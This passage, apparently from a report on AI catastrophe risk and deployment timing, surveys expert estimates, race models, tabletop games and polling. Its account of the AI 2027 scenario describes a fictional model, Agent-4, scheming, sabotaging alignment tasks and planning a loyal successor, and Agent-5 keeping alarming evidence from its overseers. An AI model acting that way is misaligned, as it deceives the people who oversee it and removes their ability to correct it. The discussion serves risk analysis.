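Outsiders may also lack the evidence to estimate the risk. In November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported that the company's AI development was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data because one of its founders said it could help competitors. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not have been surprised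 by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's report was enough to change their predictions. All of them now think AI will probably outperform the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027. Before the report, the one who expected this soonest had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

### Asking the experts

Researchers lack frequencies and reliable tests, so they ask people who know the field. AI Impacts ran its fourth large survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

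The main question was how likely respondents thought AI progress was to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania adds in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which is a little strong, since three quarters put the risk at 1% or higher.

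Those who replied may differ from those who didn't. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano wrote that if worried researchers were three times as likely as others to respond to the previous survey, the 40% of respondents who gave a risk of at least 10% might represent only 20% of the field. The same bias in the newer survey would reduce 51% to about 26%. Nobody knows whether such a bias exists or in which direction. AI Impacts also thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, whose beliefs affect release dates most directly, because they publish less than they used to.

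The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, asks a panel of experts more specific questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round from May and June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and it asked separately about slow and rapid progress in AI up to 2030. The median expert answered:

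| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An expert who is unsure how fast AI will progress can therefore find both 2% and 10% plausible. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) attributes about half of the variation across all the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Much of the uncertainty would thus remain even if we knew which expert to trust most.

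### Why argument doesn't close the gap

In 2022 FRI held a tournament in which 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) and 89 experts discussed threats to humanity for several months. FRI rewarded them for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The two groups still disagreed widely about the chance of extinction from AI this century. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* puts the resulting estimate at about 3%, a single number that doesn't show this disagreement.

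In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. The median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the median sceptic put it at 0.12%, more than 160 times lower. The institute also asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median answers were 32% and 1%, so changing the question reduced the ratio to 32 but widened the gap from about 20 percentage points to 31.

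Some of the disagreement is about when a catastrophe might happen. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. But a sceptic who expects the danger in 2300 can sincerely acknowledge the risk and still see no reason to delay releasing a model in 2027.

### Other questions, other people

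Estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of these risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more. FRI's experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% or less over a similar period. But MIT's definition includes a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms, whereas FRI's requires more than 800 million deaths, so the two panels may not disagree.

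Choosing different respondents can change the answer even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used nearly the same question as AI Impacts. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. People who go to an event about AI risk are presumably more worried than average. The Harvard question also specified "unimpeded" AI development, which may have led people to disregard any protective measures they expected.

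Estimates of the risk vary with the wording of the question, even among the same respondents. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording. Forecasts of when AI will arrive vary far more. In the newer survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2098 for the automation of every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing.

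Some researchers decline to estimate the risk. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the replies. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put it between 60% and 80%, others thought it was low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to estimate it. Averages and tables of expert estimates leave out the third group, so they make the field look more confident than it is.

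Individual researchers' estimates can be just as hard to compare. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). If the hazard is constant over each period, 70% in three years is a yearly hazard 38 times that of 10% in ten years. Williams's condition may explain part of that gap.

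That condition also makes it hard to use such estimates to decide when to deploy. Some of FRI's forecasters gave low figures because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. One of Hanania's readers also suspects that optimistic forecasts take into account governments banning or restricting the technology. If so, a developer can't treat a 2% estimate as permission to go ahead, because the forecaster may have said 2% on the assumption that developers would have to stop.

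### Multiplying guesses

Another approach is to break the disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith did this in his report on power-seeking AI, for catastrophe by 2070. The first column of numbers below shows his estimates. In the other two, each of the first five steps is ten percentage points less likely or more likely.

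| Step | Carlsmith | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 30% | 50% |
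| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All of them** | **5%** | **1.8%** | **12%** |

Few people could defend 40% against 30% or 50% for any of these steps, yet the totals differ almost sevenfold. In the earlier waiting-time formula, if research halves the risk every seven years, the optimist deploys immediately and the pessimist waits almost 14 years. (Carlsmith himself later raised his estimate to more than 10%.)

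Splitting a risk into more steps also tends to lower the estimate, because people hesitate to assign 99% to any step. Someone who assigns 90% to each of ten steps ends up with 35% overall, though they thought every step very likely. The list may also leave out other routes to the same disaster, which makes the estimate too low. Someone who is too optimistic about one step is probably too optimistic about the others, so the errors add up instead of cancelling.

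Breaking the problem down still helps people find where they disagree. Two people who estimate the risk at 2% and 12% can discover that they differ mainly on whether alignment is hard, and then look for evidence about that.

### "Cannot rule out"

Developers seldom publish a probability of disaster when they release a model. They tend to say whether it has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. When they aren't sure, they may say that they cannot rule it out, as OpenAI did in August 2026 about GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities before releasing the model. That phrase is consistent with both a 2% and a 60% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. It describes the company's evidence but doesn't give the odds, which anyone deciding whether a release is worth the risk needs to know.

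The effect on the release date depends on what a company's rules require when the evidence is unclear. Suppose two developers recognise the same hazard, have the same evidence, and think there is a 10% chance that their models have crossed the threshold. One has a policy of holding a model back until it can rule that out, say by getting the chance below 1%, so it waits. The other releases on schedule because its policy is to hold a model back only once someone has shown that it is dangerous.

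A company also chooses which tests to run and how long to spend on them. If it will delay deployment only when danger is proven, it has little incentive to look hard for danger. Requiring proof of safety instead gives it a strong incentive to test, though it may be tempted to stop at the first reassuring result.

### The least worried developer goes first

When several developers can each deploy an AI alone, errors in their estimates of the risk lead to earlier deployment, even if the estimates are right on average. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose the true risk is 10% and each of five developers will deploy if it estimates the risk at below 5%. None would deploy if they all knew the true risk, but a single estimate below 5% is enough for one of them to deploy.

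If the five developers' estimates are log-normally distributed around 10%, with a standard deviation of a factor of two, about two thirds of estimates will fall between 5% and 20%, and 16% will fall below 5%. The chance that all five developers avoid an estimate that low is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the chance that at least one deploys is 58%.

| Typical error | One developer | Five developers | Ten developers |
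|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 1.5 | 4% | 20% | 36% |
| A factor of 2 | 16% | 58% | 82% |
| A factor of 3 | 26% | 78% | 95% |

Developers' estimates may differ by more than a factor of three. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the lower quartile was a tenth of the median. If developers' estimates were spread that widely below the true figure, there would be a 93% chance that at least one of the five would deploy. Developers who test their own systems might agree more closely, but METR's three time horizons suggest they could also differ considerably.

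The curse can also be measured in years. If the true risk is 10% and estimates are typically off by a factor of two, the lowest of five estimates will average about 4.5%. If research halves the risk every seven years, the waiting-time formula implies that the developer with the lowest estimate will deploy about eight years earlier than it would with the correct one, provided it would otherwise have waited at least that long.

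These figures are based on the assumption that the developers' errors are independent, and they probably aren't. Companies hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and use similar tests. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives an extreme example of shared influences. It put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the models' answers centred on about 10%. These answers shouldn't be counted as 241 separate opinions, since the models learned from much of the same text.

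If half of the variation in the five developers' errors came from shared causes, the chance that at least one deploys would fall from 58% to about 41%. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance would fall to 16%, but whenever one deployed, all five would, and no competitor would have a higher estimate that might make them reconsider.

Developers could reduce the problem without a law by sharing their estimates. If the five pooled independent estimates and acted only on the geometric average, they would deploy by mistake 1.3% of the time. A developer whose estimate is the only one below 5% should at least suspect that it has missed something. But pooling requires each company to believe the others' figures, and in Tan's race a company gains if its rivals overestimate the danger and hold back. Companies may also need to share the kind of evidence that Anthropic withheld even from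 readers of METR's report.

### Does not knowing favour waiting?

People use the uncertainty to argue both for delay and for deployment. The argument for delay is that waiting has option value, because the developer may learn the size of the risk before deciding whether to launch. Suppose a lone developer thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, which averages to 10%. If success is worth 1 and disaster is worth −10, launching now has an expected value of −0.1, so the developer shouldn't launch. If a year of research would reveal which figure is right, the developer could wait and launch only if the risk were 1%, and waiting would be worth about 0.42. A developer that knew the risk was fixed at 10% would gain nothing by waiting.

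But the year of research may not settle how large the risk is. The sceptics and the worried participants still disagreed widely at the end of FRI's exercise, and a model that can recognise tests may pass them indefinitely. If more time brings no better evidence, waiting until we know more means never deploying, and a developer is unlikely to accept that because of a risk estimate nobody can defend.

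A company that wants to deploy can use this uncertainty as an excuse. It can cite a respectable expert who puts the risk below 1%, and correctly point out that critics have no data to refute the estimate. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some critics of the surveys argue that speculation about extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination. That may be a reason to spend more effort on those harms, but it isn't evidence that the chance of extinction is low.

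Uncertainty about the risk seems a weaker argument for deploying than for waiting, because the low estimates are as poorly supported as the high ones and the loss would be permanent. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under most established risk management frameworks and would require action. Another of Hanania's readers argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy of reducing the risk by several orders of magnitude. That is a reasonable view of how much effort the problem deserves, but the estimate still affects when to deploy. Under the waiting-time formula, if research halves the risk every 1.4 years, a developer who puts the risk at 2% waits less than two years, and one who puts it at 17% waits six.

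In AI Impacts' survey, researchers who saw a high risk did not always want slower progress. Asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Since 51% had put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more, roughly one researcher in six or more must have given a chance that high without preferring a slower pace, unless quite different people answered the two questions. Opinion may have shifted since the survey was answered in late 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

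## Scenarios, tabletop exercises and laboratory race games

Researchers can say in a survey that they want slower progress without giving anything up, but a company would sacrifice a great deal if it shelved its best model while a competitor was two months behind. Few companies have had to make that choice, so some researchers explore it through fictional scenarios, tabletop exercises or simplified games.

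### A vote in October 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By September 2027 in the story, its best model, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human. Agent-4 is also misaligned and plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

OpenBrain's safety researchers begin to suspect that Agent-4 is scheming. When they add random noise to copies of the model, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. The researchers also experiment on models they made misaligned on purpose, and find that the company's methods could not reliably detect or remove scheming. But the probes are prone to false alarms, and none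 of this proves that Agent-4 is scheming. The safety team wants to shelve the model, but management hesitates because China's leading AI company, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

In the scenario AI 2027, a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times in October. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The government sets up a committee of officials and company managers to oversee OpenBrain. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead. The chief executive suggests continuing at almost full speed with more safety training and monitoring.

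The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, partly because of public pressure and partly because its members fear the model. In the other, it lets the work continue. The evidence, the headlines and the Chinese rival are the same in both, and two members changing their minds would have reversed the vote. On this account, recognizing the risk is enough to make the committee decide, but it does not determine what the committee decides.

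### How long the slowdown lasts

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate. Outside experts question isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory lies, and get the model shut down. OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English but makes AI research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Three models later, OpenBrain has a superintelligence. The safety case and the tests look sound, but opinions differ on whether the system is aligned.

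| Milestone | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence exists | December 2027 | April 2028 | 4 months |
| Senior officials consult the best model | December 2027 | February 2028 | 2 months |
| The public gets superhuman AI | mid-2028 | May 2028 | about none |

The last row is surprising. The public waits just as long in the race ending, because OpenBrain at first keeps its best model for itself and for powerful customers. If the officials' use counts as deployment, the slowdown delays it by about two months. (The people in the race ending have also heard the warnings, so a world in which nobody noticed the danger might have moved slightly faster still.)

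Even this much delay takes more than recognition of the risk. Government officials sit on the committee, and in November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him power over private industry, to effectively shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%. It needs the extra capacity because DeepCent catches up by December.

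Later warnings in the same ending cause no delay. In April 2028 some of OpenBrain's staff beg for more time because AI systems wrote most of the safety case for the new superintelligence. The company carries on because DeepCent is close behind. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned in the way Agent-4 was. Slowing down would put it further behind, so it adopts an alignment method that isn't expected to hurt performance. This resembles the motivated blindness that one of Dai's critics described.

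In the race ending of AI 2027, more people become worried, but AI development does not slow down. Chinese researchers frighten their leader with evidence of misalignment, and he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them.

Recognition of the risk also becomes harder to sustain in *AI 2027*. The next model, Agent-5, is good enough at office politics to keep alarming evidence away from the committee. By 2028 people ridicule those who predicted disaster, because no disaster has happened. Dai's argument assumes that a problem stays visible until somebody solves it, but in this scenario the dangerous system helps to hide it.

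The four-month delay is roughly what Kokotajlo and colleagues needed for their more hopeful ending, not an estimate of how long worried people would wait. They wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. They also think the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower. If the delay scaled in proportion, it would last anywhere from 24 days to 20 months.

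AI 2027's account of ordinary releases may be more informative, because it depends less on a single vote. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 after competitors match its previous model, and Agent-3-mini in July 2027 after they begin to approach its unreleased models. In both cases the date depends mainly on what competitors have just released. Outside evaluators get Agent-3-mini only a week before launch, and their early results suggest that it could help amateurs design a biological weapon if somebody removed its safeguards. OpenBrain launches anyway, relying on those safeguards and its control of the servers.

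### Closer rivals and late treaties

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project reconsidered how far ahead the leader would be. In its scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind. The scenario also departs from the part of the group's earlier slowdown ending in which OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

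The shorter lead leaves less time for a unilateral pause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's slowdown uses up a two-month lead by December, so a company with a one-month lead would presumably lose it in half the time. But the US government can restrain American rivals more easily than Chinese ones, provided it also recognises the danger.

An agreement between governments might remove the problem, but in both endings of *AI 2027* it comes too late. In December 2027 of the slowdown ending, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a pause. The easiest version to verify would have both countries switch off their AI chips and admit inspectors. A country that secretly kept 5% of its chips running could still do research at about 5% of its former speed, which might not matter for a few months but would matter over several years. Neither side trusts the other not to cheat, and neither wants to be seen to give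 in, so they agree on nothing. They sign a treaty in July 2028 in the slowdown ending and in 2029 in the race ending. By those dates the public has superhuman AI, and AI systems are doing much of the bargaining.

DeepCent also behaves differently from the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, each of which would stop once it saw the other stop. DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4, yet it rushes ahead when OpenBrain slows down. Both companies are fictional, so this isn't evidence against the model, but it shows which of the model's assumptions a group of experienced forecasters found hard to believe.

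### Acting out the race

In a tabletop exercise, other people make the choices that a scenario's writers would make for every character. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 such exercises while preparing their scenario, and say the exercises forced them to be more concrete.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI. Facilitators ran the sessions between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours. Players represent elected officials and their AI advisers, or technology executives and their teams, according to *Intelligence Rising*, by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. The centre describes the game as training for present and future decision-makers.

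The structured version of the game dates from 2019 and has four teams, two playing states and two playing multinational technology companies. In each turn, every team divides its research effort among possible technologies and chooses at most two policy actions. The teams choose without seeing each other's moves, and the facilitator resolves all the moves at once. To address a hazard it has learned of, a team must therefore use one of its two actions and give up something else it wants to do. The race models leave out this competition for attention, which real governments and boards surely experience.

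In the facilitators' experience, races are destabilising and international cooperation is crucial to reducing catastrophic risk. Teams repeatedly made international agreements, which often came under strain. Unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game. Cybersecurity was also critical. A company that withholds a dangerous model from customers can still have it stolen.

These conclusions come from a structured discussion with three senior facilitators. The research questions were about which storylines recurred, not how often teams slowed down after learning of a hazard. An agreement that appeared in ten games and one that appeared in forty could both count as recurring. One purpose of Intelligence Rising is to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risk, so a team that slows down may have learned what the designers wanted to teach. The team also gives up only an imaginary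 lead. The game seems better suited to finding moves that theorists have overlooked than to predicting how often real leaders would hold back.

### The model behind the laboratory game

Laboratory games give players much less freedom, so researchers can count their choices. The main example for AI grew out of a mathematical model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In the model, developers who skip safety work move s times as fast as careful ones, but have a probability p of losing everything they have earned. Developers mostly imitate whoever is doing better, so successful strategies spread.

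When the prize is large and close, its value per unit of time matters most. If the whole prize, won at the careful speed, counts as 1, two careful developers get ½ each on average. Two reckless ones get s(1 − p)/2 each, because they finish s times as fast but lose everything with probability p. When a reckless developer faces a careful one, the reckless one gets s(1 − p) and the careful one gets almost nothing.

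Everyone is better off being careful if ½ is greater than s(1 − p)/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/s

But carefulness spreads through the population only if it also does better against an even mix of careful and reckless opponents, which means

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If recklessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, everybody is better off taking the risk when it is below 33%. Above 78%, developers become careful without being forced. Between these limits, they would all be better off if everyone were careful, yet recklessness spreads. If developers act on the risk they perceive, raising their estimate from 40% to 70% does not change their behaviour, while raising it from 70% to 80% changes almost everyone's. If recklessness makes a developer three times as fast, the middle range, where developers need regulation, runs from 67% to 89%.

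Han and colleagues find the same limits when the setback also hits other racers. A setback in their model only cancels winnings, and a careful developer who has lost the race has hardly any to cancel. In Tan's race, sharing the disaster changes the result completely because players can lose far more than they could have won.

Developers in Han's model are more careful when the prize is distant. At a 60% risk, reckless developers dominate when the prize is near, and careful ones dominate when it is far away. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, restraint became harder the further away AGI was. The results probably differ because a disaster destroys what Han's developers have accumulated, so they have more to lose in a longer race, whereas the RAND countries keep their extra income from racing.

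### People who know the exact risk

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned this model into a two-player game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) describes the rules and results, and reports a repeat of the game with language models. In each round, both players secretly choose Safe, which moves them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves them 1.5 steps and earns more points that round. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players share them.

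The winner then risks losing every point in a disaster. The probability of disaster is a stated maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. For example, if the maximum is 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing every point. The loser faces no such risk and keeps the points from each round.

From these rules one can work out the average score of a player who always makes the same choice in a nine-round race:

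| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10%, racing is the better choice whatever the other player does. At 60% and 90%, a player with these two options should match the opponent, as in the coordination games described earlier.

Players can also mix Safe and Unsafe steps. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe step wins. Even at the 90% maximum, that step carries only a 10% risk in a nine-round race, and it raises the expected score from 59 to 99. But if the opponent copies each move, an early Unsafe step leads to a tie and lowers the score to 54. So even for a player who understands the danger perfectly, restraint may make sense only if the rival responds to the player's moves.

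A simulation in which strategies spread by imitation predicts Unsafe choices 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. Domingos and Han's preregistered comparison of human players found no clear difference between the 60% and 90% conditions, where the simulation predicts a steep drop in Unsafe choices. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average. At each level of risk, some people almost never chose it and others nearly always did.

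The opponent's previous move predicted players' choices better than the stated risk did. Players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent did, and to take more risks when they were behind. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, so they need confirmation. They are more consistent with the theory of races in which rivals can observe each other than with the idea that each developer assesses the danger and decides alone.

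The game also allows a rough estimate of delay. If there were no risk, Unsafe would be the best choice in every round, and a player would advance 1.5 steps each time. People choose Unsafe 56% of the time, so they advance 1.28 steps per round on average and would take 17% longer to cover the same distance. At that pace, a project that would otherwise take 18 months would take 21. If people always chose Safe, it would take 27.

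Unlike real developers, these players knew the size of the risk and how to avoid it. Only the winner faces the danger in the game, so holding back protects a player more than it would if a rival's system could kill everyone. But the stakes are low. The worst possible score is zero, only about five points below what a careful loser gets against a reckless opponent, and people might be much more careful with their lives. Because these differences could bias the result in opposite directions, it is hard to say whether 56% is too high or too low as a guide to AI companies.

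### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-person game. The table shows six of them alongside the human players, with the extra time worked out in the same way:

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Extra time to cover a fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 29% |
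| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 18% |
| Humans | 56% | 17% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 10% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 6% |

The models were much more uniform than people. Every Claude Opus 5 race followed one of two patterns, both beginning with Safe choices on each side. In a broader sorting by style, 99% of GPT-5-nano's games counted as cautious starts, compared with 39% of human games. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people but a different mix of styles. Each model played against copies of itself, so a cautious model usually met a cautious opponent, which probably made it easier to stay cautious.

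Such models probably don't all understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected scores correctly only 17% of the time. Its Unsafe rate ranged from zero to about 33% depending on the story used to present the same game. The newer models may track the race better, but plausible moves alone don't show that they do.

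A short description of the executive the model was playing could also affect its choices more than anything else did. When GPT-5-nano was leading a race with three to five players, it chose Unsafe 6% of the time if it had one of the two most cautious descriptions and 63% of the time if it had one of the two most risk-tolerant ones, under the same rules.

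## What the public believes and whether it moves decisions

The players in Domingos and Han's game knew the exact chance of disaster and could respond with their next move. Most people have only a rough idea of the danger from AI, and very few decide when it is released. Public awareness can delay deployment only by influencing those who do, such as a company's directors, or those who can overrule them, such as regulators.

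### How worried people are

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel:

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

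The latest row comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 people in late June, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Concern jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has barely moved since, although researchers and company heads kept issuing warnings. The June survey was too early to capture any reaction to the warnings of autumn 2026. Answers to a different question have changed recently. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten American adults told Gallup and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

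Americans seem to be unusually worried about AI. Pew has also surveyed 24 other countries, and *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports less concern in many of them than in the United States.

Pew's question covers everything from lost jobs to irritating chatbots. Fewer people, though still many, are worried when pollsters ask about extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, of whom 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) reports an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in which 33% of Americans saw a high risk of extinction, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk that it would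 eliminate many jobs. YouGov found 41% at least somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, but that question doesn't mention AI, and some people were presumably thinking of nuclear weapons.

None of these questions covers whether the danger has a fix. Someone who fears extinction but assumes engineers will solve the problem in time gives the same answer as someone who knows nobody has a solution. The polls therefore probably overstate how many people recognise that the hazard is unsolved.

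### Wanting a slowdown and voting for one

Support for slower AI development is much broader than fear of extinction. In a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). An Economist/YouGov poll in May had put the share saying "too quickly" at 71% (Tech Newsday, 2026, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*), but comparing results from different pollsters is a poor way to tell whether opinion changed over the summer.

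In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

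These questions don't mention how long the delay should be, so a politician can't infer a date from the answers. A person who wants two more weeks of testing and one who wants to wait twenty years would both say that AI is moving too fast. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a poll in which voters wanted the next president, who takes office in January 2029, to back a slowdown.

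Few people had made AI a priority by the middle of 2026. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named it as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, while about 2% thought extinction was likely and included it. So most of the 6% were probably worried about something else, such as jobs.

Grace's inequality suggests an explanation for this apparent irrationality. A voter who thinks one vote will not change what AI companies do has little reason to base it on AI, however bad the outcome would be. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, expressed a similar view in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He mentioned the film *Terminator*, said his main worry was losing his job, and added that he could do nothing to control AI.

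AI seemed to matter more in the November midterm elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This is consistent with Jain's 6%, since a voter can have many major factors but only two top issues. The question also combined AI with data centers, which people often oppose because of their effects on the local environment. In CBS News's exit poll (2026), the economy was the most important issue, followed by the state of democracy.

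Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centers. Of these, 21 were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Such measures are binding and could slow AI companies by making computing power scarcer. But the companies can build elsewhere, and the Cato Institute cites Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. A zoning rule is also a very indirect way for voters to keep a misaligned system off the market.

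### Whether information changes minds

To learn whether telling people about a danger changes what they want, researchers have to choose at random who is told, which an ordinary survey doesn't do. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present harms or praised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms.

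That is good evidence that a message can change how worried people say they are. It is much weaker evidence about deployment, because people can be worried without supporting a pause, and an answer given just after reading a headline may not last. If a headline raised support for a pause by ten points and half of the remaining effect wore off each month, less than one point would remain after four months. Campaigners would then have to repeat the message for as long as they needed the support.

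The wording of a question can also give people information that influences their answers. After the open letter of March 2023 called for a pause in AI development, YouGov asked people whether they supported one, but first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. People who agreed might have been worried about AI or might simply have trusted the signatories. YouGov later tested three wordings, which was sensible because politicians need to know whether people would still support a policy after hearing its opponents describe it.

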